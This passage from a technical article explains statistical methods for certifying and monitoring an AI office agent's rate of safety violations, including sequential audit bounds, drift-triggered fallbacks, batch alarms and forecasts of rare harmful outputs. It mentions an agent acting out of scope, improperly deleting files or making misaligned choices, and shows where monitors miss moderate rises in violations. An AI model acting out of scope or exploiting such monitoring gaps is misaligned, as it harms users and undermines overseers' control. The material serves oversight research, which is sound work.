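Being free to stop therefore requires about 45 to 60 per cent more audits with a sensible prior, and about two and a half to four times as many with even bets, but a single violation does not end the test. If violations occur at half the budgeted rate, the policy passes after about 30,000 audits. The fixed test in the last row of the earlier table needs only about 19,440, but it rejects such a policy 18 per cent of the time.

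The form of the bound matters more than the prior. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a Hoeffding-type sequence to decide whether a language model answers a given question falsely too often. Its upper bound is

p̂ + √(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

Mbodji and colleagues have the same logarithmic term but measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses the actual shape of the binomial distribution. Their upper bound is the rate u above p̂ at which

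n × [p̂ log(p̂/u) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − u))] = log(2 log₂(2n)/δ).

When every audit is clean, each one adds about u to the left-hand side with KL but only 2u² with Hoeffding's inequality, which is 500 times smaller at u = 0.001. As printed, the formulas require about 6,300 clean audits with KL and 3.4 million with Hoeffding.

The KL figure is too optimistic because the formula permits a further error of about δ/(2 log₂(2n)) each time n doubles. These errors add up without limit, so the bound will exclude the true rate if monitoring goes on long enough. In the Hoeffding version, the large slack at low rates hides the problem. Mbodji and colleagues' worked example also contains a mistake. For 7 faults in 2,500 items, they give an upper bound of 0.48 per cent and call the dataset clean at a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. Their formula gives about 0.83 per cent, so the decision should still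 be pending.

### Monitoring a policy in use

A certificate covers one frozen policy on one mix of tasks. If the tasks change, the violation rate can rise while the old clean audits keep the average across all audits low.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a bound only for a recent window. Their system, Drift2Act, monitors unlabelled signals such as the model's uncertainty and requests more labels when these suggest a change, within a fixed total budget. It draws the cases to label uniformly from the window. While the upper bound stays below the threshold, the model stays in use and receives at most corrections that need few resources. When the bound rises above the threshold, the system hands cases to people and may return to an older model or retrain, with a minimum wait between such steps. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no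 safety violations with moderate use of resources on two image benchmarks and a synthetic stream.

For the office agent, this rule would keep the fallback on nearly all the time. With 200 audits per 10,000 episodes, even a single valid look at the data needs a window of 150,000 episodes in which the audits find no violations. The company could instead keep the policy running after it passes the acceptance test and react only to evidence that the violation rate has risen.

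Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a batch of 200 audits contains two or more violations. An agent whose violation rate equals its budget triggers a false alarm about once in 57 batches. If the rate rises to ten times the budget, the alarm comes after 1.7 batches on average, but if the rate doubles, the alarm takes about 16 batches. In that time, the agent would produce about 160 more violating episodes than its budget allows. This kind of monitoring protects against large failures, but ruling out a moderate one requires a new acceptance test.

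### Forecasting rates that audits cannot reach

If the maximum allowed violation rate is 1 in a million, the zero-violation test needs 3 million audits without a violation, or 15,000 batches of 200. The alternative is to measure a quantity that varies continuously, even in episodes without a violation, and extrapolate from it to the rare violations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the probability that a given query produces a bad output. A query may look harmless in one try and still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their method has four steps:

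1. Measure this probability, P, for a few hundred or thousand queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log P).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the office agent's riskiest task in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of an improper deletion, and its riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the straight-line forecast it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in tasks. The forecast is 10⁻²·⁷ for the riskiest task in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 per cent, for the riskiest in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·², the last forecast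 would be about half as large.

Jones and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of much larger samples. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
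| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The quantity in the second row is the closest to a violation rate, and its estimates are off by a factor of about six on average. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. The tests reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set.

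The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that ten points are enough to estimate the shape of the tail. It also needs a way to measure P that takes little compute. For most tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific output directly from the model. To count any useful harmful answer, they sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and searched them for keywords. No audit team could read a million logs, so a company would have to forecast something like the probability of a delete command, which is not the same as the probability of acting out of scope.

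Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extrapolate from a small model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to estimate how often random inputs make it choose a particular next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

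Their main activation method splits each input's final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. This gives n² artificial activations from n real inputs, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large for 1 input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the probability is 1 in a million, but without independence it could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. The method makes the parts uncorrelated, but they could still be dependent at extreme values.

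Wu and Hilton found that searching for inputs that trigger the token and reweighting them gave better estimates than activation extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) disputes that ranking. The search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real application. Without the adjustment, activation extrapolation did better than the search methods, although it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

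Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It estimates what fraction of activations pass a first threshold, then what fraction of those pass a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the fractions. If one in ten pass at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because the distribution it assumed for the activations had the wrong tail.

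Of the two activation methods, the staged one was usually better when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally. The older one tends to overestimate, so it was better when underestimates were much worse than overestimates, as they are for a company deciding whether to accept a policy.

All these results are forecasts, because their accuracy depends on an assumed tail shape that no audit has tested at the rates in question. An exact bound from 2,995 clean audits is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time for any agent, as long as the audits are random and correct. Forecasts can be judged only by their past errors, on other models and at rates high enough to check by brute force. A high forecast is a good reason to reject a policy or to examine the tasks that produced the forecast, but a low forecast can't replace the missing audits.
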